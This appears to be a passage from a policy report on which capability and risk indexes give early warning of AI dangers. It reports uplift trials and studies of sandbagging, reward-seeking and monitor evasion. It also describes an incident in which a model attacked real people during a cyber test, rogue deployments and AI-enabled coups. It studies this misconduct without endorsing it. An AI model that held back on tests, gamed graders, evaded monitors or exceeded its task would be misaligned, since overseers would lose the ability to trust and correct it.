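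Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI did help people get further, since the group with it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

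So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got past a planning step. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most lacked the practical skill. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had a workable plan, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. Participants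 did the planning entirely on a computer, and the models often gave them bad advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The trial's sessions ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Developers had released stronger models by then, which weakens the trial as evidence about current models. A policy threshold based on laboratory trials like this one would always be set using outdated models.

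Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take the opposite view, that practical skill hardly matters, and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Automated laboratories could also supply some of the missing skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Chinese laboratory in which agents turn written requests into experiments. Its human staff still prepared materials and dealt with equipment failures, and Turner notes that its creators did not show that a novice could do dangerous work there. A lack of practical skill probably still stops many novices, but that may change.

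### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

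People can still perform badly after a large relative improvement. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy in the study at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. A policy that required action at "a fourfold increase" would treat a rise from 5% to 20% the same as a rise from 20% to 80%, so a threshold also needs to include an absolute level of success.

The models alone often did better than novices using them. Uplift studies can therefore underestimate what a model can do, because their results include the user's mistakes. Such studies are appropriate if the threat is an amateur using a chatbot, but not if it is an agent that does the work itself.

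The UK AI Security Institute studied a narrower task, writing instructions for a laboratory procedure that recovers a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those without it (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as almost five times more likely, which overstates the effect if many people could succeed without AI. If 10% could, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the success rate to 34%, not 47%. The institute also says it has seen novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has published less detail about those studies than Hong and colleagues gave about theirs.

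*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A safety case that covered only novices would miss these users.

### A cryptographic attack for $100,000

In cybersecurity, AI can do the whole job without relying on an amateur to carry out any of the steps. HAWK, designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

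Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving a scheme's strength from 100 bits to 50 would reduce the work from about 10^30 steps to about 10^15. According to The Hacker News (2026), the larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, and the result did not extend to the other candidates. HAWK's designers still withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

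The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in computing, and the person who occasionally guided the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. No system in use was threatened, so the attack had almost no commercial value and did no direct harm. In an average of completed work, it would have counted as one more finished task. But a similar result against a widely used scheme would be worth far more than $100,000 to a hostile government. A general capability score might have suggested that the model was strong enough to attempt such an attack, but nobody could have used it to predict that HAWK would be the scheme to fail.

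People who use the model as an assistant have gained less. RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a simulated attack from start to finish. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

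Refusals held some participants back. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times. The trial also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. Still, the two results probably differ in part because RAND tested what people could do with help, while Anthropic let agents work mostly by themselves. A framework that relied only on human trials would underestimate attacks that agents carry out mostly by themselves.

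### Why twice as many flaws did not mean twice as many attacks

AI has also helped people find flaws in ordinary software. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German report by KIberblick, cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,222 new flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

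Harm can grow even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222. If both the share and the doubling were exact, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled as well.

Other data suggest a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. That list and VulnCheck's data cover different sets of flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations may now register flaws, which increases the total even if the software is no worse.

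Whichever figure is closest, harming someone with a flaw takes much more than finding it. An attacker has to write a working attack, find a target that matters, and strike before the owner installs a fix. Many people who search for flaws are defenders, who report them so that others can repair them. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and by Cisco's count attackers had already exploited one of them. In July, a VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

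The low share is therefore evidence that ability alone does not determine harm. It is much weaker evidence that the ability is safe, because attackers don't need thousands of flaws. A single flaw in software that every hospital uses could do more damage than all the others combined, yet it counts the same in a percentage as a flaw in a little-used photo editor. Attackers may also catch up, since they can use the same models.

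Neither the number of recorded flaws nor the number of exploited flaws would make a good index by itself. Recorded flaws increase early, but mostly because of useful work. Exploited flaws track the harm much more closely, but their number rises only after the attacks have begun.

### Does general capability predict hazardous capability?

If dangerous abilities always rose with general capability, a policy could use one general score for all of them. Ren and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of many language models, they combined benchmark results into a single score for general capability, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. More capable models answered more questions correctly on a test of hazardous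 knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Companies still rely on the link between general and specialised ability when they use broad exams to decide which models need closer testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends exams whose results correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, but warns that two models can do equally well on broad exams even when one has improved in a narrow, dangerous area.

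Even if general and hazardous capability are strongly correlated, models with the same general score can differ substantially in hazardous capability. If the correlation were 0.9, the general score would explain 81% of the variation in hazardous capability between models. But among models with the same general score, the typical spread in hazardous capability would still be 44% of the spread among all models (the square root of 1 − 0.81). The correlation is probably weaker among frontier models alone.

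In a more recent Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. The participants wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it and then revised with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

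The study counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model met this standard only for radiological weapons. Yet experts rated its instructions as expert-level or better in a substantial share of cases in every field:

| Field | Plans with expert-level instructions | Material improvement |
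|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model's chemical and radiological instructions were about equally good, but only the radiological ones materially improved people's plans. Amazon then trained the model further against the radiological risk and improved its content filters, and a repeat test found that the model no longer met the standard.

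Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone cannot predict such differences. They tested only one model, so they could not calculate a correlation across models, and some of the variation may come from using different scenarios and graders in each field. But a single general score can't distinguish four results from the same model. Nobody carried out the plans, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much can go wrong between a good plan and a finished experiment.

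General capability therefore seems to be a fairly good predictor of what a model knows about dangerous subjects, but a much weaker predictor of what a particular person can achieve with that knowledge. It is a good reason to start testing a model for specific dangers, but it does little to justify skipping those tests when the model is close to the frontier.

### Which index would give the first warning

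The table assumes the developer tests a model before release. "Average usefulness" means measures such as completed tasks, hours saved or revenue. It excludes trials of how much a model helps attackers.

| Threat | General capabilities index | Average usefulness | Likely first warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known pathogen | Rises early, but cannot show whether practical skill is still a barrier | Almost no signal | General index, then biology tests on a computer; laboratory trials come much later |
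| A trained team develops a new biological weapon | Rises early | Almost no signal | General index, then trials with trained people |
| Someone misuses a specialised biological design tool | May not cover the tool at all | Almost no signal | Direct tests of the tool, alone and with a general agent |
| A non-expert plans a radiological attack | Gives one score for every kind of weapon | Almost no signal | A planning trial for that kind of weapon |
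| A novice attacks a computer network with AI's help | Rises early | Weak signal from paid security work | General index, then hacking tests and human trials |
| An agent finds a serious flaw in software or cryptography | Rises early, but cannot identify the target | Weak signal from paid security work | General index, then tests of agents working alone; counts of exploited flaws come too late |

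## What deception does to each measure

All of these early warnings come from tests, and a test measures what a model can do only if the model tries. A model that sandbags, or holds back on purpose, lowers the index, so the safeguards arrive late. Another model might do excellent work while pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. Its scores would be accurate but would look the same as a trustworthy model's.

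Better tests of ability can help with sandbagging, but hidden aims require a measure of propensity, or what a model tends to do. A model's ability can rise while its propensity to misbehave falls. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is careful but leads clients into more dangerous places.

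### Holding back on tests

A model can stay under a threshold by underperforming only a little. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards at 65% on a hacking test, and a model can solve 70 of the 100 tasks. If it deliberately fails ten of those, it scores 60% and the policy does not require the safeguards. A model that held back this much on every benchmark would lose 4.4 points under the ECI formula, with the slope of 0.1 used earlier. The best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so the model would be hiding about four months of progress.

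A model has more to lose by sandbagging at real work, because people hand less work to a model that does it badly. But it could underperform only on certain tasks. If safety research makes up 5% of the work a company gives its agents, and they do that part half as well as they could, total output falls by only 2.5%. The company's speed-up would look almost the same, but its safety team would get half the help it should. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses "diffuse sandbagging", or underperformance spread across many tasks, separately from other threats.

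OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has recent evidence on whether developers would notice. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, which shows an ability rather than a tendency. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that the monitors read, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

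Models have also deliberately underperformed without being told to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety documents in which Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Cheating usually raises scores. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For a safety threshold, a score that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low, because it triggers safeguards early. But a regulator who sees only the final score cannot tell which error it contains.

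### A good worker with hidden aims

Suppose 10% of models conceal their aims. Honest models pass a useful task 99% of the time, and concealing models pass it 95% of the time. Of 1,000 models, 891 of the 900 honest ones would pass, along with 95 of the 100 concealing ones. The chance that a model that passes is concealing its aims is therefore

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.095}{0.986} \approx 9.6\%$$

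The pass has lowered the estimate from 10% to 9.6%, which is almost no information.

A long record of success lowers the estimated chance that a model is concealing something only if concealing models are worse workers than others, and nobody knows whether they are. If they are slightly worse and the results are independent, 100 passes in a row would lower the estimate to about 0.2%. If they instead passed 99.5% of the time, perhaps because they were more capable, the same 100 passes would raise it to about 16%.

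A test designed to tempt the model would be more informative. If concealing models passed it only half the time, a pass would lower the estimate to 5.3%. But if they recognised the test four times in five, and behaved exactly like honest models whenever they did, about 89 of the 100 concealing models would pass, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.1%. A good test of propensity can therefore be nearly as uninformative as a test of useful work if models recognise it.

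A high usefulness score can increase the danger from hidden aims. People give more permissions to a model that does good work and check it less, so a model that hides its aims gets more chances to act on them as its performance improves.

### Training that teaches models to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model could learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both behaviors earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the developer can't tell from ordinary results which one the model learned.

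Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. For others, the documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training because a model given the same claims in a prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

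In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran each condition about 300 times.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
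| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also gave models beliefs about the grader's preferences in harmless points of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

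To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority, then tried to identify that authority. They mostly succeeded, although the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of the four tests. They also examined models that others had trained to cheat for reward. One of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

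These results come mainly from one training run of an older model, and OpenAI's finished products do get safety training. The trend was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. Still, the late o3 version illustrates the problem in the arithmetic above, because it would look honest in any test where it predicted that honesty would be rewarded.

### Can a model choose its pretraining loss?

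A model can fail a task on purpose by giving a wrong answer. It has little chance to predict badly on purpose during pretraining, because every step adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which would tend to remove whatever caused the bad predictions. This protection is weaker for a finished model, because reinforcement learning has changed how it responds to text.

Loss is also measured before the stage of training in which the tendency to please graders grew, so it is a better measure than a benchmark score if the worry is that a model will hide its ability. It has no such advantage if the worry is a dishonest developer, who can distort loss more easily than benchmark results.

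A regulator could use loss to cross-check other scores. If a model has much lower loss than its predecessor but does no better on tests, it may be sandbagging. But the check would catch only large discrepancies. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but were 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model could hide about that much ability gained in reinforcement learning and its loss would still look consistent with its test scores.

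Pretraining loss cannot reveal a model's aims. The early and late versions of o3 started from the same pretraining and so share the same loss, yet the late version was far more willing to break a promise to satisfy the grader. Loss therefore has only a narrow advantage as a measure of ability, which is that a model can hardly make itself look less able than it is.

| Measure | Can the model lower it by holding back? | What happens if a capable model hides its aims? |
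|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Hardly | Loss is the same whatever the aims |
| Capabilities index | Yes, by failing test questions | The score stays high |
| Time horizon | Yes, by failing long tasks | The horizon stays long |
| Speed-up of research | Yes, though broad underperformance makes it less useful | The speed-up rises with the quality of its work |
| Delegation depth | Only indirectly, because people decide what to delegate | Depth rises as people come to trust the model |

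### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI took actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

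In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI (2026) later confirmed the attempt caused no real-world harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month also went outside their assigned tasks to get a result.

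Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying the run for the institute in a simulation without internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

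With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Even so, a regulator who measured propensity by interviewing Mythos 5 would have got a reassuring and badly wrong answer.

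Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave clearly invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, but they never saw it give such reasons for the opposite conclusion. They think its motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish. If they are right, the incident is evidence that a strong drive to finish useful work can cause harm without any secret long-term plan.

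### Does the danger rise with the index?

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They classified the reasons models gave for stopping, but those classifications are only indicative.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
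| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%. A policy based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous would have been right about these models and about the step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, but wrong about Mythos 5.1, which attacked about one two-hundredth as often as Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic achieved this by making the model less intelligent or less useful.

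The fall is not strong evidence that danger can decline while both kinds of index rise, because the later models also became better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. They may have behaved well because Anthropic trained them better, or because they realised they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. The institute concludes that it cannot confidently attribute the good behaviour to better alignment.

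Recognising a simulation can distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. A model that treats a test as simulated may attack more readily than it would outside the test. Astra's 32% could therefore overstate the danger, while the low figures for the newer Claude models could understate it. Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

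GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks. Like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same propensity might get past those obstacles and attack much more often.

A policy therefore has to account for both ability and propensity. Suppose an older model attempts an attack in 60 of every 100 runs and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, which gives six successes. A newer model attempts an attack in only 1 of every 100 runs but succeeds half the time, which gives an average of 0.5 successes. The newer model is safer despite its greater ability. But if it recognised the tests and held back, and its true rate is 20 attempts per 100 runs, it would succeed ten times and be more dangerous than the older model. A mistaken estimate of propensity can do more harm when the model is more capable.

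### When limited ability is the main reassurance

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful work without anyone noticing. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic lists several ways it might be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes.

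Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

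Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Because the review was still critical, it is fairly credible evidence that the weaknesses are real, though a deeper investigation might have found either more problems or better safeguards.

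The argument that a model is safe because its ability is limited holds only until models improve enough. Suppose it holds until models can do 40 hours of skilled work without being noticed, the best model can do 10 hours, and the number of hours doubles every four months. The argument will then hold for eight more months. If the model sandbags and appears able to do only five hours, the company will think it has a year. Sandbagging is therefore most dangerous when a model's safety depends on its limited ability.

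Once that argument no longer holds, the company can call the risk low only if it shows either that its models have acceptable aims or that its safeguards would stop them if they did not. Catastrophe may still be unlikely, because the models may have no harmful aims. But according to METR, Anthropic's evidence on both points was too weak in August to support calling the risk low. If the evidence does not improve in time, the company would have to keep the more capable models away from sensitive systems or stop using them.

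The change could come soon. METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a strong reason to measure capability even when the real worry is propensity, because a capability index can show when the argument will soon stop holding. But a general score is too broad. A model could improve greatly at mathematics without getting any better at hiding its work, or learn to hide its work while its average score barely moved. The tests have to cover the particular abilities whose absence is keeping people safe.

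### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried assessing ability, motive and monitoring together. Its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused on the threat of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
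|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and company information on internal use | They could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
| Would they attempt harm? | Real incidents, cheating in METR's tests, training incentives and companies' own experiments | They routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
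| Could an attempt succeed? | Experiments on model reasoning, company information and a test of Anthropic's monitors from inside the company | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could fail |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

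The findings on ability show why neither general intelligence nor usefulness would have been enough to judge how dangerous the agents were. The agents were already very useful on long projects, so a policy keyed to usefulness alone would have led to an overestimate of the danger. They were weak at stealth, which limited what they could do without being caught, but that weakness would hardly affect an average score over software tasks.

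METR drew its evidence on motive mostly from what agents had done in real work and difficult tests, and gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity or staged demonstrations of misalignment. This was sensible, because many models now recognise those last two kinds of test. But incident records contain only behaviour that somebody noticed, so a model that hid its aims well would appear in very few of them.

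METR tested monitoring more directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and planning. Models at the time needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade monitors that read their reasoning. That reassurance is also temporary, because it holds only as long as models reason in text that people can read and that reflects what they are doing.

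This approach can detect changes that a single index would miss. A company could become riskier because its monitors got worse, even if its models stayed the same, or safer because it fixed them. METR also assesses the whole company and can repeat the assessment periodically, whereas many risk assessments cover one model when it goes on sale. This is useful because the threat may begin with internal deployment, before the public has heard of the model.

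The result is a judgement rather than a number, so it is hard to write into law as an automatic trigger. Two competent teams could read the same incidents and disagree about motive. METR also needed access to secret models and internal information at four companies. Its findings describe the agents of February and March 2026. By July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator relying on those findings would already have needed a new assessment.

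## When AI power or AI failure is concentrated

Most of the indexes so far describe one model, or the work that one organisation does with it. A model has the same ECI score whether one general or a thousand competing firms control it, and the same time horizon whether ten hospitals or ten thousand depend on it. These differences matter because a small group could use AI to seize or keep power, and a fault in one popular model could stop many services at once.

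### Why leaders might need people less

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. A coup can fail because some soldiers or officials refuse to carry out orders. A leader whose AI systems could do their jobs would need to persuade far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

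Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, any one of whom could stop it, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI that never refuses replaces 50 of them, the chance rises to about 8%. If it replaces 90, the chance is about 60%. Real plotters pick loyal people, and one refusal may encourage others, so the figures are only illustrative. But the danger rises faster as more of the jobs are automated. In this example, the first 50 replacements add about 7 percentage points, and the next 40 add more than 50.

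*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting to seize power, and while the economy grows quickly. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both systems need human work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it.

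Drago and Laine make a similar argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare AI to oil, which lets some governments fund themselves without investing in their people.

In all three accounts, power shifts because AI does work that people used to do. A mediocre model that could run a tax office would reduce a president's need for tax collectors, while a brilliant one that nobody employs would not, so the argument depends mainly on usefulness. Average usefulness across the whole economy would still be a poor index, because automating soldiers, police and auditors matters much more here than automating illustrators. Intelligence matters more in another route to concentrated power that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a few officials get exclusive access to superhuman systems for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use that advantage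 before AI had replaced many workers.

### Objections to the power argument

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because AI companies need customers, lenders, electricity and permission to build, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, politics and culture affect one another, so companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion. Resistance might fail for this reason, but the argument doesn't establish that it would.

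The comparison with oil is also less gloomy than it seems, because Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the revenue. If AI is similar, countries that settle who controls the gains before the money arrives are much more likely to share them. Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks would also help, because armies and ministries adopt technology slowly.

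Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would partly restore the check that soldiers and officials now provide. The check would be weaker because a hundred copies of one model would probably all decide the same way. A plotter would have to defeat the model's training only once, instead of persuading a hundred people. This is a good reason to audit models for built-in secret loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. They also recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, so that no faction has them to itself, and enforcing rules against misuse.

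### The strongest models are not on the market

The first people to use a new model work for the company that made it. The model has no customers or revenue at that stage, so a measure based on the market would miss it.

The gap between unreleased models and those on sale can be large. When Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, the company had not released the model with the lowest loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, gives figures for three unreleased models and for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on sale. It adds that the November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally.

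| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a bigger step than the 4.7 points between Claude Fable 5, from June, and Fable 5.1, from August. OpenAI has a similar gap. Its own unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's private code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

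Internal models may also be better at the work that matters most inside an AI company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses an unreleased system that Anthropic's August report calls Model 2. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suggests several innocent reasons for keeping it private, including that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal tasks or worried that a release would speed up competitors.

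These reasons may be good, but they leave the most capable systems with the fewest people. A capabilities index would show the gap if companies had to report scores for internal models, but it would not show who may use those models or who decides. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives part of this information for one company. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a trust of outsiders with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. If Anthropic abolished this division of control, neither its benchmark scores nor its sales figures would change.

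### Where the computing power goes

Outsiders can learn more about internal use from how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An index based on customers would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of the company's spending on compute.

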